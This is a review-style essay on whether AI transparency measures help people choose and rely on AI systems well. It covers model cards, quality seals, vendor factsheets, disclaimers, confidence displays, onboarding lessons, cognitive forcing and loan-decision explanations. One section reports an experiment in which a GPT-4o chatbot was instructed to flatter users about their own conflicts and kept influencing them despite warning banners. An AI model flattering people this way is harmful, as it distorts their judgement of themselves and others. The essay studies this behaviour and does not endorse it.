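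Some participants worried about what the card left out. One developer found it a little simple and suspected that something was missing from the big picture. Bogucka and colleagues do not see cards as a replacement for detailed reports, particularly when a company has to prove it complies with the law. A hospital committee could sensibly read the card first and have one member check the report for the facts on which the decision depends.

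### What moves patients

Patients can often refuse an AI system that a doctor suggests, though they rarely choose one from a list. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) asked 340 US patients about an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause blood clots.

In the first of two experiments, patients saw 16 pairs of labels for the app. The labels varied in eight pieces of information, and patients said which version they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The table gives the average change in the probability of choosing a version, in percentage points.

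| Change to the label | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| States that a regulator has approved the app | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| High accuracy instead of low | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| States that the patient's own clinician checks the results | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| States what the AI adds to usual care | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Data sharing only if the patient opts in | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| States that medical experts endorse the app | +7.3 | +9.0 |
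| Tested on outside data, not only the developer's own | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Proactive safety audits instead of reactive ones | +0.1 | +0.7 |

Patients paid most attention to signs that somebody competent was in charge. A lay person can't easily check an accuracy figure, so relying on a regulator or a doctor is reasonable, provided that they do check it.

Patients' indifference to outside testing is more worrying. An accuracy figure from the developer's own data may not hold elsewhere, as hospitals found with the first version of Epic's sepsis model, so outside testing affects how much anyone should trust the accuracy figure on the same label. Zhu and colleagues suggest that patients found such procedural facts too abstract, or that the wording reassured them that basic protections were in place. The exact ranking deserves limited weight because the size of each effect depends on how much the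 two versions of an item differed. A larger gap between "high" and "low" accuracy would probably have moved accuracy up the list.

In the second experiment, patients rated four labels one at a time, which is closer to how a doctor would offer a device. Approval, high accuracy and a clinician's oversight again made them more willing to use the app. Information on what the AI adds to usual care had mattered a good deal when patients compared labels in pairs, but it no longer did. Patients may notice that a label lists no benefit only when they see another label that does.

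The same label had a larger effect on patients with high reading health literacy. High accuracy raised their willingness to use the app by 21 points, compared with 8 points among other patients. Regulatory approval raised it by 20 and 6 points, respectively. Nearly four in five participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so the average effects may overstate how much a label would affect patients in general.

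The experiment measured what makes people accept a device, and most of the changes in the table only add favorable information. A provider could use the results as marketing advice. Patients would be better informed only if their acceptance rose for good devices and fell for poor ones. The response to accuracy is the best sign of this, because the accuracy information on the label could be unfavorable as well as favorable.

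### Seals and quality labels

A seal reduces disclosed information to a single mark. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 practitioners, most with technical backgrounds, labels for AI models modeled on the EU's energy labels. The practitioners liked how quickly they could compare models, though some misunderstood parts of the labels. Their trust depended heavily on who awarded the grades, and they disagreed on whether companies should be allowed to grade themselves.

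Experiments have been less encouraging. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated adviser. One group was told nothing about the adviser's quality. A second group read that a reliable agency had certified it as unbiased. A third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed it would take their investment preferences into account. A control group imagined using a certified human adviser instead.

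The seals had almost no effect on people's trust or on how much they invested, but they did affect how well people felt they understood the adviser. Participants' trust changed substantially when they later learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed.

People may have been reasonable to ignore the seals, since an adviser can be unbiased, or provably respect a client's wishes, and still choose poor investments. But they gave more weight to one good or bad result than to a mathematical proof, and a single result is also weak evidence about an adviser.

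The wording of a label can change how people feel about AI without changing their judgements. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them about three situations involving AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly alter their judgements, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. Similarly, warnings on a flattering chatbot lowered people's trust in it but hardly reduced its influence on them (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2026).

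Two differences between the experiments may explain why a bare accuracy figure had an effect in Erlei and colleagues' study when these seals did not. Their participants compared ten systems side by side, each with a different figure, while each person in the adviser experiment saw one adviser, with or without a seal, and had no alternative. The figure was also directly relevant to what participants were paid for. This suggests that a quality label is most likely to change a choice when every competing product has to carry it, as with the hygiene grades that restaurants display in some cities.

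### What happens in real purchases

No published field study appears to have measured whether transparency documents change which AI systems organisations buy. The nearest evidence on actual choices comes from Liang and colleagues, who added model cards to models on Hugging Face and found that downloads rose by about 29% relative to 92 similar models they left alone. This doesn't show that people chose better.

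*Learning From the Best* (2026), a later study of 66,909 models on the same site, examined which features are associated with popularity. It recommends that model cards include runnable code, complete instructions for using the model and links to the underlying paper. These features make a model easier to start using. The study left to future work the sections on limitations and intended use, which matter more for choosing a model well.

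*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) came closest to observing purchasing. The researchers studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions that US state and local governments ask AI vendors to fill in. More than 300 public bodies use it. The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and assessed 39 completed forms.

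The forms generally described a system's purpose well, and 16 of the 39 received the top score for this. But 21 contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Vendors that did give results had not tested on public datasets, so an agency could not readily compare two products. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test.

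Vendors had little reason to give more detailed answers. The completed forms are public and searchable, and several vendors saw them mainly as a way to get noticed. Some agency staff did not want technical detail either, and one cared only about how the product would solve the problem. Others used vague answers to prompt questions. This may be the form's most practical benefit, since an agency that asks what "90%" means before signing can still decide not to buy.

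In many purchases, nobody compares products, so a better transparency document can't affect the choice. City employees interviewed for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) reported that cities often acquire AI without competitive bidding. Staff can buy cheaper tools with a government payment card at their own discretion, and in some cities the people responsible for AI governance did not know which tools their colleagues were using.

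### Can online participants stand in for organisations?

Some of what Erlei and colleagues found should apply to professional buyers. A hospital can rule out the worst systems in the same way as a participant earning ten cents an answer, and professional buyers who have comparable accuracy figures should use them at least as well. In the experiment, every system had an accuracy figure, all the figures were true, and participants knew how often they were misleading. But more than half of the vendors in Kuehnert and colleagues' sample gave no figure at all, so today's documents probably help buyers less than the figures in the experiment helped participants.

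The reluctance to delegate is less likely to carry over to organisations' purchasing decisions. Participants who delegated gave up a task of their own, whereas a purchasing committee decides about other people's work and may be under pressure to cut costs or to be seen using AI. Organisations could easily adopt too much AI instead.

Unlike the participants, organisations can run a trial, question the vendor, hire an expert and write accuracy requirements into the contract. But they learn more slowly. Participants found out within seconds whether each answer was right, and still misjudged how many of the AI systems were lemons. An employer that buys one hiring tool every few years may never find out whether the applicants it rejected would have done well.

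The experiment's lemons were also unusually bad. Anyone who tried a system that gets 85% of yes-or-no questions wrong would notice. Real products are more likely to differ by a few percentage points, or to fail only for certain groups of people, and such differences are harder to convey in one figure and to notice afterwards.

None of these studies has measured whether professional buyers choose better because of what they read. Researchers could partly fill this gap without waiting for a field trial. They could give procurement staff realistic bids for the same kind of tool, randomly vary what the documents disclose, and include one product with a defect that a careful reader could find. They could then compare how many staff reject the defective product and how many wrongly reject sound ones under each version of the documents.

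## Do warnings, instructions and training change how far people rely on AI?

After an organisation buys an AI system, its staff or customers repeatedly decide whether to act on the system's output. Few of them will open a model card when they do, so providers and deployers try to convey some of the same information in other ways. They display warnings or confidence estimates, train people in advance, or design the interface so that people have to think before accepting an answer.

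### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified. Each conversation lasted eight turns. One group saw no warning, and the other three saw a banner above the chat throughout:

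- The AI notice stated only that the chatbot was AI and not human.
- The sycophancy warning added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The harm warning added that such agreement has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives differences in averages from the group with no banner, measured in standard deviations. A difference of −0.15 would put the average person who saw the banner at about the 44th percentile of those who did not. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

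| Outcome | AI notice | Sycophancy warning | Harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | (below 0.08 in size) | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | (below 0.08 in size) | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | (below 0.08 in size) | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | (−0.05) | (−0.08) | (−0.09) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | (+0.03) | (+0.06) | (−0.01) |

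The AI notice, which is close to what Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires, had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and want to return to it less. But people who saw them were about as convinced as everyone else that they were in the right, and no more willing to apologise.

The paper's title slightly overstates the contrast. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by almost as much as they lowered trust in the chatbot's performance (−0.08 or −0.09, against −0.11), though only the effect on trust was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that effects smaller than 0.15 would not matter much. Their margins of error for the belief of being in the right extend to −0.19 and −0.20, so the warnings may have had an effect above that threshold. Every group talked to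 the sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show what share of its influence a warning removed. The warnings seem to have had little influence on people's judgement of themselves, and possibly none.

A label can lower people's trust in a chatbot without changing its influence on them. They can take the banner into account when they rate the chatbot, but their view of the conflict comes from eight turns of sympathetic conversation, and the warnings did not make them feel any less understood. The researchers cite earlier work in which flattery still affected people who recognised it as insincere. They also suggest that people may believe a broad warning but think it applies to others. The banner also didn't offer a second opinion, so people who concluded that the chatbot was biased still had no better account of who was at fault.

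Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found a similar gap with a different kind of label. They showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, and about half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had written it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for it. This is weaker evidence about influence because everyone read the article, so we don't know whether it had changed anyone's support in the first place.

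### General disclaimers

The most common warning on AI products is a fixed statement that the system can make mistakes. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people deal with false answers from AI and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these experiments, medical students making diagnoses took ChatGPT's advice about as often with such a warning as without one.

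Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three steps that a warning is meant to prompt: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and acting on what the check finds. A general disclaimer helps only with the first step. Most experiments measure only the last, so when a warning fails, researchers usually can't tell at which step.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* used 400 participants to test three changes to a language model's advice. One added a disclaimer, one highlighted words to show the model's uncertainty, and one gave the reasoning without the answer, so that people had to work it out. Participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, each time before and after seeing the advice. The changes reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, because people also followed less of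 the good advice.

The nurses in the earlier example, who got 20 of 30 disputed cases right, show how this can happen. Suppose a warning halves how often they follow both right and wrong advice. Over-reliance falls from 40% to 20%, so they resist wrong advice 8 times instead of 6. But they also follow right advice 7 times instead of 14, so their correct decisions fall from 20 to 15.

The disclaimer improved appropriate reliance on the logic questions, the best result here for a plain warning, but not on the bean jars. A reminder to check may help only when people are able to check. People can test an argument step by step, but they can't count the beans in a jar when some are hidden behind others.

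Todkar (2026) claims in the subtitle of *The Transparency Trap* that AI disclaimers "create overconfidence" in high-stakes decisions, but the study does not support this. Fifty-two people read short passages on finance, medicine and AI, with or without a disclaimer, and rated how far they trusted each passage, how likely it was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced them. They made no decisions, and Todkar did not compare their confidence with their accuracy, so the study could not detect overconfidence. The paper also reports no comparison of trust with and without a disclaimer, which Todkar would need to show that disclaimers cause overconfidence.

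The question about the disclaimer's influence evidently did not measure it, since people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5. Ratings from people who saw one ranged from 3.23 to 3.40, depending on where it appeared, and the differences were not statistically significant. The claim that disclaimers can backfire rests on written comments, such as one from a participant who felt that the warning made the AI seem aware of its limits. Disclaimers may well have this effect, but so far it is only a hypothesis.

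### Systems that state their own uncertainty

Unlike a disclaimer, a confidence figure can vary from answer to answer. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that displaying the AI's confidence helped people follow correct suggestions and resist incorrect ones. Displaying the AI's past performance did not have this benefit, and people still tended to follow wrong suggestions. This would make sense if people need information about the specific answer, since a good track record is equally reassuring whether that answer is right or wrong.

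The form of the message strongly affects how far people rely on AI. Of the three interventions in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, highlighting uncertain words had the least effect on reliance, and it lowered people's opinion of the advice. A model may give two synonyms similar probabilities while giving a false claim a high probability. Readers who don't know that the highlighting marks uncertain words rather than uncertain conclusions will look for errors in the wrong places.

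A system can also show uncertainty without giving a number. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two best answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They could therefore tell the two situations apart a little, but still followed the model most of the time when it was wrong.

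Knowing when to distrust the model would not have helped them much. When it was wrong, people who rejected its suggestions were right only 28.9% of the time, compared with 22.0% for those who adopted one. Knowing that a system is unsure improves a decision only if the person has a better source of information. A doctor can order another test, but someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may have no other source.

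### Teaching people where a system fails

Onboarding is training that people receive before they start working with a system. The most ambitious version teaches them which kinds of cases the system handles badly. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the preparation of such lessons. They tested them on a task in which people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. The method works as follows:

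1. A first group of people does the task alone and then with the AI, which shows when they tend to rely on it.
2. An algorithm searches for groups of similar cases in which those habits cause errors. For each group it compares the errors people make now with the errors they would make under a simple rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI". It keeps groups where the rule would save enough errors.
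3. A language model describes each group in words. The algorithm looks for photographs that the description fits but that lie outside the group, and for ones inside that it fits badly, and the language model rewrites the description. One description ended up as a clear, uncongested highway at night.
4. New users try an example from each group and learn whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description, the rule, and how accurate people and the AI are on such cases.
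5. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues also tried the lessons on multiple-choice exam questions, with GPT-3.5 as the AI. Some groups saw the relevant rule beside each case, with or without lessons beforehand.

| Condition | Accuracy, traffic lights | Accuracy, exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
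| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, no lessons, rule on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, after lessons, rule on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 points. People who had taken the lessons also decided faster, in about 6 seconds per photograph instead of 8.

Everyone in the experiment first saw a sheet, much like a model card, that gave the AI's accuracy as 90% on photographs with more than five traffic lights and 62% on those with one to four. People who had the sheet but no lessons did no better with the AI than without it. The lessons therefore helped in a way that the sheet alone had not. Because every group saw the sheet, its own effect is unknown.

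Practice with feedback may account for much of the gain, so it is less clear that the content of the lessons made the difference. Another group, which practised with feedback on examples from a rival algorithm but saw no descriptions or rules, reached 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the task can't explain the gain, because this group did not improve significantly. But the two trained groups differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9.

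On the exam questions, the lessons had no effect. GPT-3.5's explanations often indicated that it couldn't answer, which may have made the lessons redundant. People were also much less accurate than the AI, at 53% against 73%. Overruling the AI on a topic improves accuracy only if the person would do better on it, so a user who is right half the time should still follow an AI that is right 55% of the time, even after learning that the topic is one of the AI's worst.

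Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other reasons for the failure, starting with whether language models have error patterns worth teaching. They counted a topic as a pattern if the model got at least a third of its answers wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such topics, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%, so someone who learned it perfectly would still have no warning of almost nine errors in ten. If this trend has continued with newer models, their remaining errors will be harder to teach because they are more scattered.

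Stringham and colleagues also found that Mozannar and colleagues' method described known failure patterns poorly, and that showing a language model the AI's wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better. They argued that researchers should measure whether people can predict the AI's failures, since people may know that an answer is doubtful even when they can't improve on it. They gave 20 people lessons from the earlier study, and 18 of them became better at judging when to use the AI. The average improvement was large, at 0.88 standard deviations.

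That result needs a better test because participants judged the same questions before and after the lessons, there was no untrained comparison group, and most participants were doctoral students in the field or their friends. Stringham and colleagues recruited people they knew because online workers in a pilot had misunderstood the task or not tried. After the lessons, participants' accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied descriptions to questions the descriptions did not fit.

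### Short lessons and direct experience

Few employers will build lessons around a system's own errors. A short general course is cheaper and would probably satisfy the weakened duty on AI literacy in the EU AI Act, but it may have little effect on reliance. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* cites a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a brief AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT.

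People also learn by watching a system fail, but what they learn can be crude. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants saw an AI tool for drawing diagrams make one, three or five errors, then bid for the chance to use it on a paid task. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It made no significant difference whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams. Participants seem to have noticed how often the tool failed more than what it failed at, although we can't tell from a single bid whether they also learned which diagrams not to use it for, which is what onboarding is meant to teach.

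### Model cards that people can query

An interactive model card lets readers try the model as they read about it. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that classifies a sentence's sentiment as positive or negative. Readers could type in their own sentences, upload their own data, and compare the model's accuracy for different groups. The card warned them when a group was too small for a reliable result. The team designed the card after interviewing ten experts, then showed it to 20 business and data analysts who used such models at work but had no formal training in machine learning.

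The analysts first read a standard card for the same model, and almost half could not correctly say afterwards what the model did. Readers of any model card can't use its error rates if they don't know what the model is for. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work.

These opinions do not show that people choose or use models better with the interactive card. Every analyst saw the standard card first, so they already knew something about the model when a researcher demonstrated the interactive one. The interactive card also had less jargon, a clearer layout and a summary at the top. Crisan and colleagues point out that developers could add most of this to an ordinary card. Even the interactive card did little to explain unintended uses, and one analyst asked, "how would I know what [is] unintended?"

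Trying a few examples can also give false reassurance, since a model that is wrong about 10% of sentences will get ten in a row right about 35% of the time. Being able to upload a whole dataset to the card is more useful to deployers, because they can test the model on their own cases. This mainly helps them decide whether to adopt a model, and would be of little use to a recruiter looking at one applicant's summary.

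### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an easy answer. It comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists or pause to rule out an alternative diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. The 199 participants saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer carbohydrates but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

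In the ordinary versions, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. One of these versions also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure, which made no significant difference. In the three forcing versions, people had to choose for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. These three did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them. It shows how well people picked the ingredient to replace.

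| | No AI | Ordinary advice | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter. Even with forcing, though, people who had the AI's advice did much worse when it was wrong than people who had no advice.

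Forcing also hardly changed accuracy across all the meals. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so these averages imply that when it was right, people were right on roughly 72% of meals with ordinary advice and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore lost people nearly as many correct answers on these meals as it gained them on the meals the AI got wrong. This makes it most useful where following a wrong suggestion does much more damage than ignoring a right one.

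People found the forcing versions significantly more complex, but the small drops in trust and in willingness to use them were not significant. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't. When the AI was wrong, success on the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort. Among those who don't, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved about equally at picking the ingredient to remove.

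Later results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some containing planted errors. Before giving their verdict, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. They recommend the questions about assumptions, because people who answered them accepted the fewest faulty drafts. But that group did significantly better only than the "what if" group, which accepted the most faulty drafts, and not significantly better than people who were asked no questions. Participants still found the "what if" questions more helpful.

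A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants, contradicts the raw figures on two points. The questions about assumptions are associated with less accurate feedback than no questions, and the faulty drafts appear easier to judge than the sound ones. Someone may have coded the outcome backwards, in which case the adjusted result would also favour the questions. Until that is settled, deployers can't rely on the experiment to decide whether to use them.

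*Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing techniques made automation bias worse in some studies. The techniques it mentions include having people read the source first, highlight passages, or formulate their own answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested a related design, a version of the advice that left out the final answer. This made people better at sticking to their own right answers on both tasks, but they took significantly longer.

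### Timing, specificity and effort

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* sorts remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence for themselves, such as cognitive forcing, and those that help people understand the system, such as onboarding and stated confidence. The remedies also differ in when they reach people, how closely they fit the case, and how much work they require.

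| Approach | When it reaches the user | What it is specific to | Effort for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | At every output | Nothing | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | At every output | The individual answer | Little |
| Onboarding | Before first use | Kinds of cases | One session, repeated when the model changes |
| Interactive model card | Mostly before adoption | Whatever the reader tries | As much as the reader chooses |
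| Cognitive forcing | At every output | Nothing | Some at every decision |

A disclaimer does little even though it is on the screen at the right moment. Specific information seems to matter more than timing. Blanchard and colleagues single out a 2023 experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three tasks. Mozannar and colleagues point out that this experiment used simulated AI systems and made-up descriptions. The descriptions could therefore be accurate by design, but real ones are often inaccurate.

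Advice can fail even when it is timely and specific. In Mozannar and colleagues' experiment, each case was shown beside a rule that applied to it, but the rules did not significantly improve accuracy on the traffic lights. On the exam questions, people who saw the rules without lessons scored about five points lower than people who saw none, though this could be chance. People may have treated the rules as a second piece of advice to obey. Among those who had taken the lessons for the traffic lights, people who also saw the rules chose the AI's answer directly for 67% of photographs, compared with 26% for people who did not, and were slightly less accurate.

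Cognitive forcing gives people no information about the system. It prompts them to use what they already know, so it can do little for someone who knows less than the AI. It also slows every decision. Tuttle and colleagues counted about 24 false sepsis alerts for each true one, so a 30-second wait before every alert would take nurses about 12 minutes for each true alert and delay treatment for the patient who needed it.

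A hospital could reduce that drawback by interrupting people only where it knows the system is weak. For example, the software could ask for a nurse's own assessment before displaying a sepsis score, but only when the score is unreliable because the patient's blood count is missing. None of the experiments here tested this approach, and the hospital should try it on a few wards first, because the rules beside the photographs must have looked just as sensible before they were tested.

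## Do explanations of individual outputs improve decisions?

An output explanation reaches the user with each result and concerns that case, unlike a disclaimer or a training course, so it should help a loan officer or a nurse decide whether to act on the output. Researchers have tested this in dozens of experiments. The most informative ones compare people who see only an AI's advice with people who see the same advice and an explanation.

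### Five ways to explain one refusal

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 and recommends approval at 50 or above. An applicant who earns 2,500 euros a month and has no credit history asks for 20,000 euros. The model gives a score of 41, and a loan officer has to decide whether to follow its recommendation to refuse.

| Form | What the loan officer might see |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | No credit history: −18. Size of the loan: −9. Income: +6. |
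| Examples | The three most similar past applicants, with the model's verdict on each: refuse, refuse, approve |
| Counterfactual | "You would have been approved if you had asked for 14,000 euros." |
| Rule | If an applicant has no credit history and asks for more than 18,000 euros, refuse. |
| Written reasons | "The applicant has not yet shown that they can repay a loan, and this one equals eight months' income." |

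SHAP, a common method for calculating feature importance, starts from the model's average score and divides the gap between that average and the applicant's score among the applicant's details. If the average is 62, the three figures in the table add up to −21 and give the score of 41. Programs find counterfactuals by searching for changes to the application that would reverse the verdict, and rules by searching for conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same verdict. A language model can turn any of these explanations into prose. It can also write its own justification, which may have little to do with how the scoring model produced the 41.

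Even if all five explanations are accurate, they describe only the model, so the loan officer can't learn from them whether this applicant would repay. The counterfactual may still help the applicant, who can ask for a smaller loan or contest the refusal, and the EU's Court of Justice suggested this form of explanation with that use in mind. Most experiments have addressed the separate question of whether explanations help the loan officer.

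### What the early experiments found

Early experiments seemed encouraging, because people made better decisions with explained advice than they did alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with explained advice, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people defer to it will improve their accuracy, and letting the AI decide alone would improve accuracy further.

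Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short human-written argument for the logic questions.

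On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the highlighted words were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers also tried highlights chosen by a person, with a counter-argument whenever the AI was unsure. This version didn't significantly improve accuracy, but on the beer reviews, 70% of the participants who saw it said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

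An alternative to explaining a complicated model is to use a simple one whose workings people can see. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) tested this by having people predict the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used two or eight features. Some of them could see how the model weighted each feature. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped. Seeing the workings also made people worse at correcting the model's large errors, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them. In figures that Bansal and colleagues took from this research, people's average error was $331,000 alone and $232,000 with a model's help, compared with $200,000 for the model alone. Being able to predict a model's output helps a hospital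 choose a system, but evidently doesn't ensure that a user will notice when the model is wrong.

A smaller experiment separated the effect of the AI's advice from the effect of explaining it. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) asked 300 people to predict either strangers' incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. The advice made people more accurate about incomes, but also showing them the rule behind it made no significant difference. Neither the advice nor the rule improved predictions of reoffending.

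Most of these participants were online workers without training in the task. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) instead studied 457 American hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the AI's predictions. The explanations marked the parts of the chest X-ray that each prediction was based on, which should have given the clinicians a chance to notice the bias.

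| What the clinicians saw | Change from their accuracy without AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 points |

The biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by eleven points. Explanations reduced that loss by about two points, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinicians were diagnosing patients from written cases and couldn't examine anyone or order another test, so the losses might be smaller on a ward. But the result counts against the hope that trained staff will use explanations to catch a biased system.

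### Better formats and conversation

Many of the early experiments tested only one kind of explanation, so another might have worked better. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared four of the forms in the loan example. Each of 288 people decided on eight loan applications. Some had no AI help, some saw the AI's verdict, confidence and test accuracy, and the rest also saw examples, feature importance, a rule or counterfactuals. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 83% accurate in tests, but chose applications on which it was right only five times in eight.

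No form of explanation significantly improved accuracy at the threshold the researchers had set in advance (p < 0.01). Counterfactual explanations came closest (p = 0.015), although participants found them harder to understand than feature importance explanations.

Counterfactuals look more promising in an unplanned analysis, which suggests that they helped people spot bad advice, as an explanation should. If wrong advice is the baseline in Cau and Spano's model, as the labels suggest, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a right decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong (e^0.87) and left them almost unchanged when it was right (e^0.03). Cau and Spano conclude instead that counterfactuals encourage people to follow correct advice but can sometimes confuse them, which fits their figures less well. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations, so the experiment needs repeating before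 a bank relies on the result.

People might also understand an AI better if they could question it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people in five groups judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. A second could also explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard. Two more got the same explanations from a chatbot with fixed questions, and in one of these groups the chatbot also referred to the person's own reasons. The last group used a chatbot built on a large language model and could ask it anything.

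The table uses the two reliance ratios, which are the share of cases in which people rightly switched to the AI's answer and the share in which they rightly kept their own.

| Group | Accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 min |
| Chatbot, fixed questions | 67% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 min |
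| Chatbot, fixed questions and the user's reasons | 64% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 min |
| Chatbot, language model | 63% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 min |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, and every group would have done better by following the AI each time. All four kinds of explanation significantly reduced people's ability to stick to a correct answer when the AI was wrong. The language model reduced it the most and took people nearly three times as long as seeing the advice alone. Each person's ratio is imprecise because only three of the ten recommendations were wrong, but the drop from 0.57 to 0.11 is too large to dismiss.

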